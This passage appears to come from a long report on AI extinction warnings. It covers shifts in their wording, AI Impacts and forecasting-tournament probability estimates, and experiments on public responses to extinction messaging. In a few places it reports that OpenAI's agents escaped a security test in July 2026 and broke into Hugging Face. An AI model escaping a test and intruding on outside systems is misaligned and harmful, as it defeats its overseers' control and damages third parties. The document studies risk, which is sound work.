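| Yudkowsky in *Time*, March 2023 | Everyone's death, as the expected result | Possibly an exception for AI that only does biology |
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Extinction, as a risk | None |
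| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Many harms, ending with extinction | Health and prosperity |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Loss of control | "A dramatically better future" |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Loss of control, misuse, economic disruption | Cures for most major diseases |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Loss of control | Scientific discovery and new treatments |

Public warnings still mentioned hopes that almost anyone could share, for cures and prosperity, but dropped posthumans, frozen patients and copied minds. Amodei did this deliberately. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggested that AI might double the human lifespan, but he advised against talk of uploaded minds because it made people take the subject less seriously.

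The timing doesn't support the explanation well, because neither softer nor blunter language was reliably followed by action. MIRI had its neutral name by 2013, Bostrom's book came out the next year, and the mild letter followed in 2015. Governments did very little about the warning until 2023, after millions of people had started talking to ChatGPT. The wording was blunter in 2023 than in 2015, and softer again by July 2026, when more laboratory employees than ever were asking for tools to slow down.

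Amodei also gave reasons other than wording for changing his mind about a pause. He wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. By September 2026, AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and in July OpenAI's agents had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that this was the first security breach Altman had felt "viscerally". Altman had known the argument that superintelligence could cause extinction since at least 2015, so he can't have needed gentler wording to understand it.

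Company leaders have their own reasons to tell such stories. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk Anthropic's real marketing department, and thinks that talk of slowing the frontier protects the companies already at it. A warning that a product may soon overpower the world advertises the product, which may explain some of the publicity. But unions and Christian organisations have no AI models to sell, and Coxon gave up his job. OpenAI also says that pausing the training of its best models in September came at a "real competitive cost", though outsiders can't easily check that.

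Progress in AI systems, and later the incidents, therefore explain the timing much better than the wording does. Dropping the transhumanist language probably mattered more for who would join. The Congress of Christian Leaders, for example, would probably not have endorsed a declaration that looked forward to posthumans. The warning's origin still puts some people off, as Bareis and colleagues cite critics who treat the whole discussion as a manoeuvre by supporters of human enhancement.

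## 2016 to 2026: the probabilities of extinction that specialists have given

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement contains no probability of extinction, but specialists have given estimates since 2016. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which has surveyed AI researchers four times. The estimates range from zero to 100%, though most are far too low to make extinction the expected outcome.

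### The surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace leads the surveys, which go to people who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. Every survey has asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and how good or bad it would be for humans. Respondents give a probability to "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example. Since 2022 Grace has also asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent gets one version of this question at random. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists the medians from the first three surveys.

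| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| "Extremely bad" outcome of high-level machine intelligence | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by "future AI advances" | not asked | 5% | 5% |
| The same, caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI | not asked | 10% | 10% |
| The same, caused by AI advances "within the next 100 years" | not asked | not asked | 5% |

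The 10% is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Different researchers answered the two versions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers, but the same discrepancy appeared in both years and is probably not chance. Naming a cause may have raised the estimates by making extinction easier to imagine.

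*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported the results of the 2023 survey, then the largest of its kind. The mean answer to the general question was 16.2%, about three times the median, because a minority gave very high probabilities. The share of researchers who gave at least 10% also depended on the wording. It was 38% for "extremely bad" outcomes and between 41% and 51% for the versions that mentioned disempowerment, according to the passage quoted in IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity*.

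AI Impacts carried out the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, when the answers were 21 months old. The Hungarian business site Portfolio describes it in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Grace's team invited 19,874 people, about 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change of opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues Grace draws on.

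Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, but only 34% of researchers favoured slower progress over the next five years, and another 34% favoured faster progress. At least one in six therefore probably thought the risk was 10% or more and still did not want a slowdown. More researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information over the next thirty years (83%) than about a powerful AI with badly set goals (46%). In a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also cites, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

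The general question covers more than extinction. Grace added "disempowerment" to include outcomes that would effectively end humanity even if some people were still alive. She acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, and that it may be a small part, since some respondents wrote about other disasters. She warns that summarising the result as a "risk of extinction" can mislead. In *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a programme on TVW, Washington State's public affairs channel, Aaron Scher of MIRI described the median view as a 10% chance "that this technology kills us all if we keep building it". He left out disempowerment and added a condition that the question does not contain.

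A respondent who read the question literally could also count it as extinction if people used AI to turn themselves gradually into posthumans.

### What a 5% chance amounts to

Suppose the chance of extinction is 5% and about eight billion people are alive. The expected number of deaths is 0.05 × 8 billion, or 400 million, roughly five times the number killed in the Second World War. This figure averages a 95% chance that nobody dies of this cause with a 5% chance that everybody does. If only a fifth of the 5% is literal extinction and the rest is disempowerment, the expected number is 80 million, not counting any deaths that disempowerment would cause. The loss is far greater on the impersonal view, which also counts the future people who would never be born.

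A median estimate of 5% is enough to support the claim that extinction is possible and should be taken seriously, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that superintelligence would certainly cause extinction. If building a superintelligence were certain to kill everyone, the chance of extinction would equal the chance that somebody builds one. The researchers in the fourth survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. If they had also thought that it would soon lead to superintelligence and that superintelligence was certain to kill everyone, their median estimate of extinction should have been around 50% or more.

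The default claim is harder to test, because respondents to the general question can assume that somebody will prevent the disaster. A respondent might be sure that superintelligence is coming and think it would be 90% likely to kill everyone if its makers had not solved the problem of control. If he is 95% confident that they will solve it in time, his answer is 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%. Someone who thinks superintelligence is mostly harmless could give the same answer, so a figure of 5% is compatible with the default claim but does not support it. One reader of Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* made a similar point, suggesting that some optimistic forecasters were counting on governments to ban or curb the technology.

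A few people have answered something closer to the default question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard debate, which adapted AI Impacts' wording and added the word "unimpeded". The median answer before the event was in the range of 40 to 60%, but the audience had chosen to attend an event on existential risk from AI, so their answers are weak evidence of what specialists think. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

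### Domain experts and trained forecasters

People who publish papers on AI are not necessarily good at predicting the future. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, held a tournament for experts on various global risks and for "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about short-term events. The organisers' *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

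The 32 AI experts gave a median probability of 3% for extinction caused by AI, the 48 experts on other risks gave 2%, and the 89 superforecasters gave 0.38%. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, points out that both the AI experts and the superforecasters ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. Each of these two groups gave AI a little over five times the probability it gave nuclear weapons. Both sets of estimates are consistent with Anissimov's and Altman's earlier claims that AI is the greatest threat to humanity, although the AI experts' figure for AI is about eight times the superforecasters'.

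The tournament's organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, so disempowerment alone did not count. They asked separately about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. AI experts put the probability of this by 2100 at 12%, and superforecasters put it at about 2%. Both groups' forecasts imply that a quarter or less of this risk is a risk of extinction.

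The institute later picked 22 people for their disagreement about AI and had them work on the question together. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned participants, all domain experts, put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Selecting for disagreement made the gap wider than in the tournament, but the result shows that two informed groups can discuss the same arguments and still differ by a factor of more than 150.

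The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures on catastrophe come from a survey in May and June 2026, summarised in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The survey again asked about the death of more than a tenth of humanity, with answers conditional on how fast AI improves.

| Median expert's estimate of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
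| If AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

None of these is an estimate of extinction. If a quarter of such catastrophes ended in extinction, as the AI experts' figures from 2022 imply, the 10% would correspond to about a 2.5% chance of extinction, though this combines answers from two different panels. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity had died. Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued in 2008 over the same question of whether people would get a chance to correct their mistakes.

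Recent experience favours the row for rapid progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what had happened over the previous eighteen months. He found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to give the superforecasters' 0.38% less weight. However, the comparison covers only AI capabilities, and predicting those correctly doesn't guarantee being right about whether AI will kill people.

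### Whether to defer to these numbers

Nobody can check an estimate of human extinction the way they can check a weather forecaster's 10% chances of rain, by counting how many of those days were wet. Forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, but Mandel notes that extinction by AI has no close comparison, so the arguments on both sides rely on loose analogies. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

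The form of the answer can also change estimates enormously. In one experiment from the 2022 tournament's report, the organisers gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers as "1 in X". These people's estimates of the chance of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. Grace replies that this has happened only once, as far as she knows, and that a researcher who really means 0.0001% would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is fair, but it doesn't show that a researcher who writes 5% has a good reason to choose it over 1%.

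Critics also question whether the respondents are representative. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) pointed out that only 15% of those invited had replied, and thought that researchers unconcerned about AI might not have opened the survey. Grace has a good answer to this. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. In 2022 she had sent some invitations under the names of MIRI and of Bostrom's former institute at Oxford, and saw no consistent effect on the response rate. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of superhuman machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. But people who have hardly thought about a subject aren't experts on it. Their 5% might be a considered judgement, or simply what people write when they mean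 "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

Selection bias is a much bigger problem for the estimates that reach the headlines. In autumn 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. According to the Czech site SMARTmania (*Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*), the interviewers used their own contacts and admit that safety researchers are overrepresented. Lists of famous people's estimates have the same weakness. The list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) runs from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and it mixes extinction with permanent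 disempowerment.

Small polls find the same spread. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked fifty Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg gave 60 to 80%, others thought the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knew enough to give a number. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models. Their answer matches the researchers' latest median, but it is hardly independent evidence because the models learned from human writing.

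Politicians have nevertheless treated the experts as if they agreed. Less than two weeks after the 2023 statement, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat "on par with the risk of nuclear war". The signatories had called for giving the two risks similar priority, which is a weaker claim. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that Guterres presented the message as the uniform view of experts and left out their deep divisions over whether AGI would be harmful and whether it would transform society. They think these disagreements come mostly from different views of how technology develops over history, and they trace one side's assumptions back to Vinge and Kurzweil. They argue that knowing how today's models work gives computer scientists no special authority on such questions, and they want a broader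 definition of expertise.

Fisher and Severini are right about the statement, since a list of signatories can't show how many people would have refused to sign. The surveys confirm that researchers are divided. In the fourth, a quarter of them put the probability at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania argues that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but that this field cannot agree on anything. He overstates the disagreement a little, because most of the researchers agree that the risk is too large to ignore.

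Grace replies that governments can't avoid guessing. Whether they rush a technology or regulate it, they are betting on the size of its benefits and harms, even if they never write the numbers down. She thinks rough guesses from many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. The surveys also refuted the belief that nobody who works on AI is worried. She does not claim that the forecasts are reliable, and would rather they prompt urgent research than have anyone act on the exact figures.

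A government needs a more precise estimate of the risk for some policies than for others. Suppose a programme of safety testing would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. At a risk of 5%, it would save 40 million lives in expectation, and at the superforecasters' 0.38% it would still save about three million, so it is worthwhile at either figure. A worldwide ban or a long delay would have far greater drawbacks, including any resulting delay to cures, and could be justified at 20% but not at 0.38%. The specialists disagree too widely for anyone to settle that kind of decision by deferring to them.

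## 2023 to 2026: tests of how audiences respond to talk of extinction

In two national polls, most Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But when researchers asked Americans in 2025 which warnings about AI would make them act, warnings about extinction did worst. Both results can be true because people can agree with a warning without worrying about it, and can worry without acting.

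### Polls on the 2023 statement

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a statement in 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It is short enough for pollsters to repeat word for word. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed in the organisation's first survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% agreed when YouGov put it to 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute in July 2023.

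Harvard undergraduates were less convinced. For *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024) sent questions to every undergraduate in April 2024. They received 326 replies and kept the 273 that passed a reading check. About 40% of these students agreed with the statement, but some of the others may have chosen "neutral" rather than disagreed. Students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree.

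When the same students described their biggest concerns about AI in their own words, Hirabayashi and colleagues counted 44 answers about job losses and nine about extinction. Roughly 110 students had endorsed the statement, so at least 100 of them did not mention extinction in their own answers.

Rethink Priorities put the statement to a new sample to find out why people reject it. In that sample, 31.2% disagreed, and the researchers sorted their explanations by theme. Some people gave more than one reason.

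| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many of those who named other problems objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and others thought climate change was more urgent. Younger objectors gave this reason more often than older ones (43.3% versus 27.8%). A person who finds the comparison absurd may still want governments to regulate AI, so the 26% in the first survey probably includes some people who would support action. Only two respondents mentioned that AI has no body, although Munkittrick had emphasized this in 2011.

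One objector had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and remarked that "here we are 39 years later". Another said they couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably. Rethink Priorities was surprised that so many people thought AI's current weakness was reason enough not to worry about it now. That reasoning holds only if there will be time to react once AI becomes dangerous. Objections based on 2023 software may have become less common since.

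### Articles, videos and an evening at Harvard

These polls asked people about a single sentence. In 2023, Alexia Georgiadis tested whether a longer warning would change people's minds, in a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of such risks. She recruited 500 residents of the United States and the Netherlands through Prolific, a website that finds survey participants, and divided them equally among ten surveys. Before and after seeing news articles or videos about extinction by AI, participants ranked the events that might cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the probability that AI would do so.

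The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Depending on the survey, between 26% and 64% of participants added AI to their list of dangers or moved it higher, and videos had a larger effect than articles. People who became more aware of the risk widely supported government regulation, but support for military involvement in AI did not grow.

Georgiadis had no control group that read about something else. People who answer the same question before and after a warning can easily guess which way the researcher expects their answers to change. Her ranking measure also counted everyone who ranked AI higher the second time without subtracting those who ranked it lower, so random changes in answers would have looked like an effect of the warning. The rise in the average estimate does not have this second problem. She didn't check how long the effect lasted. A reader of her summary warned that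 Prolific's participants are unusually liberal and educated.

In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for thirteen minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to an audience that was already worried about AI. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for thirty-five minutes and raised common objections, before the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin reported the results of audience surveys in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey questions both before and after the event.

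The participants' mean estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because participants chose from seven ranges and the median could only stay the same or jump to another range. Most participants (61%) did not change their answer. The share who agreed with the 2023 statement rose from 93% to 96%.

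Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the fifteen people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to follow the objections, such as the point that models trained on human writing might understand human values. But ten experts are too few to give this explanation much support, and they may also have changed less because they had already heard all the arguments.

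These people chose to attend, so the results can't show how most others would react to the talk. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because Soares did not convince them. Some who answered the second survey may have felt some pressure to report more alarm after an hour on the subject, even anonymously. There was no control group or later survey.

The average estimate rose by between six and seven percentage points in both studies, even though the Harvard audience's starting estimate was almost four times as high. The similarity may be only a coincidence, because the questions and audiences differ so much, but neither study supports the idea that people refuse to hear about extinction.

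### The distraction objection

Another objection is that warnings of extinction attract so much concern that they draw it away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, disinformation and lost jobs. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords also said exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers. The paper warns that rich countries could try to reduce future suffering while ignoring people who are suffering now.

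*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the objection that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and finds each step open to doubt. Critics who say the distraction comes from hype and investment, for example, have to show that hype has grown, that talk of extinction caused the growth, and that the growth drew attention from present harms. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. Companies also worry about present harms, because these damage their brands.

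Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection on individuals. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines to resemble those of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing style.

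Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious each would be. If the objection is right, people who have read about extinction should rate present harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the differences Hoes and Gilardi found, with *P* values corrected for the number of tests. A *P* value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

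| Rating of present harms, after headlines about extinction | First measured | Repeated in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 (*P* below 0.01) | +0.12 (*P* = 0.22) |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (*P* = 0.37) | +0.07 (*P* = 0.71) |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (*P* = 0.051) | +0.11 (*P* = 0.67) |

Only the perceived impact of present harms fell, and the fall just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If it had reappeared in June, it would have been the best evidence for the distraction objection, but the larger final experiment found a slight rise. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would be expected to pass the uncorrected threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so a single result that did not replicate deserves little weight.

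The headlines raised participants' rating of AI's capability to cause extinction by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Even so, participants in every group thought present harms more likely than existential ones. Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'". He and Hoes do not seem to have wanted to vindicate the people who warn of extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Hoes's post announcing the result, in which she called the existential threat "sci-fi doom".

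Their experiments are good evidence that a few headlines do not make individuals care much less about present harms. They can't show what happens after years of such headlines, since participants answered straight after reading. Participants also didn't have to choose between risks. Somebody can rate both extinction and biased hiring software nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee has to divide limited time between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. Bareis and colleagues had made this version of the objection, and testing it would require evidence about budgets and legislation.

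### Which messages people say would make them act

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to choose which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested eighteen messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered fifteen questions. Each question showed four messages at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. Respondents saw each message about three times on average, usually alongside different ones.

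This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything as very important. A message scores well if people pick it as the best more often than as the worst. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, which were the most consistent. Existential risk scored lowest of the six themes. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

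Two of the researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, one at the campaign agency Blue State, and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take the risk of extinction seriously and want regulation that would reduce it, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction theme to fail. But they were already arguing for a strategy based on jobs and relationships, and they presented the test as validating it.

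The scores are relative, so some theme had to come last even if all eighteen messages were highly effective. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 12% of people to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade 10%. People could consistently prefer the jobs message, although the extinction message would be nearly as effective. The order could be the same if the figures were 12% and 0.1%. Trippenbach and colleagues asked what would make people act but did not observe whether they acted.

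Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme. The mental health theme would have averaged about zero without one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality. Better messages might likewise have improved the results for existential risk. The researchers reply that the theme mattered more than the tactic, since messages about jobs and children did well however they were presented.

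They offer three psychological explanations for why the extinction theme failed: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives. They concede that they inferred these from research on other subjects. The first explanation fits their results badly. When focus groups discussed children and AI, participants repeatedly mentioned teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots, and these reminders of death did not make the theme unpopular. The third fits better, because a parent can imagine losing a child much more easily than human extinction.

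*From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the paper, concludes that the strategy "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change". The paper's own claim is more cautious. Its authors hope that anger about jobs or children will lead to general measures, such as independent audits and testing before release, which would also help against catastrophic risks, but they admit that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots.

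### Why agreement, concern and action diverge

The 2023 statement calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and a person can agree with that without ranking AI above any other problem. Trippenbach and colleagues report that AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem in a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries.

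People's concern about a danger depends on both how likely and how bad they think it is. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 American voters and 120 AI experts to rate the likelihood and impact of eighteen risks separately. Both groups rated existential risks as much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging. Voters gave higher ratings than experts on both scales and were more in favour of slowing AI down. Only about 1.5% of the invited experts took part, so the differences between the groups are less reliable than the pattern found in both.

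Hoes and Gilardi found the same difference in likelihood, but their participants rated the impact of existential risks and present ones, such as biased software, about equally. This seems odd, but participants may have used the top of the scale for anything very bad. If so, the ratings can't show how much worse they think extinction would be.

A voter might think there is a 40% chance that AI will take her job in the next ten years and a 2% chance that it will kill everyone. She can sincerely agree that extinction should be a global priority and still find a message about jobs more compelling, because she thinks losing her job is twenty times as likely. Reading about extinction might raise her 2% estimate to 8% without changing which message she finds more compelling. She would then count as a success in the tests by Georgiadis and Soares but as a failure in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues.

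Concern alone doesn't explain the order of the themes, however. In the Seismic Foundation's survey, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. If these figures are comparable, the themes differ mainly in how directly they affect a person's life and whether that person can imagine doing anything about them.

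Even warnings about jobs, the winning theme, may not lead to political action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to them with politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. Someone worried about their job may therefore enrol in a course instead of writing to Congress. Retraining offers no protection against extinction, so someone who takes that warning seriously has few options except politics or research.

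Average scores can also obscure strong reactions among a few respondents. If 3% of the 1,063 respondents had found the extinction messages overwhelming, that would have been about 32 people, too few to raise the theme's score much. But a movement can start with a small share of the population, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that early warnings of mortal danger moved the existing AI safety community to act, though they regard its members as psychologically unusual. If they are right, talk of extinction may help recruit committed activists but do little to persuade everyone else.

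All these studies predate July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Trippenbach and colleagues think warnings of extinction fail partly because nothing in people's experience resembles it. Incidents like the break-in could make at least a loss of control easier to imagine.

### Nielsen's paradoxes of persuasion

Warnings about extinction are also hard to make specific. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen takes the danger seriously but doubts his arguments will change anyone's mind. He describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it hard to convince people.

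The most convincing argument that something could kill everyone would describe in detail how to do it. But a description detailed enough to convince a sceptic could also help somebody carry it out. Nielsen's example is instructions for making a cheap antimatter bomb. Responsible people therefore stay vague, and critics dismiss them for it. An AI investor complained to him that "doomers" never explain convincingly how things will go wrong, and Nielsen thought this was something to celebrate.

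A strong enough argument that a disaster will happen also tends to prevent it. If somebody had shown around 1940 that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build the bomb. A warning that prevents a disaster may look foolish afterwards because the disaster never happened.

The third paradox is that if people can describe a route to extinction in full, it doesn't take a superhuman intelligence to think of it. A novelist has the same problem when writing a character much cleverer than herself, and Nielsen cites Vinge's image of "an opaque wall across the future". Munkittrick's question to Anissimov in 2011, how exactly a machine would remove the atmosphere, shows the problem. Any answer Anissimov could give would be a human plan, and Munkittrick could look for flaws in it.

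People can sometimes predict a result without knowing the steps. A novice, for example, can be sure of losing to a strong chess program. But he is sure because such programs have beaten many people, and no superintelligence has a similar record. Nielsen points out that the obstacles would exist whether the danger was real or "total baloney". The vagueness of the warnings is therefore poor evidence against the danger, and the paradoxes aren't evidence for it.

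The paradoxes help to explain why the other themes are strong. A campaigner can name a worker who lost her job or a child who died without making either harm more likely the way a recipe would, and people can understand what happened without superhuman intelligence.

Nielsen thinks people fall back on "vibe and tribe" because neither side can settle the question with evidence. He sees few of them change their minds about anything important unless their friends do. The experts at Harvard fit this description, but most of the newcomers raised their estimates after an hour. Nobody knows whether they still held their new opinions a month later.

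### Who gives the warning

If people judge warnings by tribe, the speaker should matter a great deal, and a transhumanist might be a poor choice. Field (2025) came closest to testing this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, and randomly assigned each of them one of four texts. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell (an excerpt), Bill Joy (an essay from 2000), and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher (a vivid account of the near future). The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, including one that people can always switch off a machine that behaves badly.

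None of the texts changed readers' opinions by a statistically significant amount, and the warnings did no better than the *Wired* article. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing of the warnings. But only 87 people got past the reading stage, about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect. The texts differed in argument, style and age as well as author, so readers may have found Russell's excerpt convincing because of its reasoning rather than his reputation.

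Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about safety research. Of all participants, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Omohundro's drives, or knew it only by name. He suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. His own experiment suggests that a short text is unlikely to close the gap.

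One participant complained that the argument in his text resembled that of Kurzweil, a famous transhumanist who, in his view, had simply extrapolated the number of transistors on a chip until it matched the number of neurons in a brain. Two readers of the Existential Risk Observatory's summary of Georgiadis's results disagreed about why a CNN clip with Stephen Hawking had worked especially well. One credited Hawking's reputation, while the other credited James Barrat, a smooth speaker who appeared in the same clip.

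To separate the effect of the speaker from that of the message, a study would have to give several groups the same text and change only the description of its author, for example from "computer scientist" to "transhumanist". None of these studies did that, and none tested a speaker identified as a transhumanist. They therefore don't show whether people take a warning of extinction less seriously when it comes from someone who also hopes to live forever.

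## 2023 to 2026: transhumanists who reject the extinction framing

Many people who hope to live forever reject the extinction warning. Max More, the philosopher who co-founded the Extropy Institute, answered the pause letter of March 2023 with an essay, "Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress". Cannon (2023), in *AI Apocalypse*, reports that More called a six-month pause "a terrible idea" and thought bombing data centres would be even worse. More argued that China and Russia would ignore a pause. He also expected computers to keep improving during the pause, so that AI would leap ahead when training resumed. He pointed out that people have predicted global disasters for centuries and have consistently been wrong. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it.

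### More and Wood

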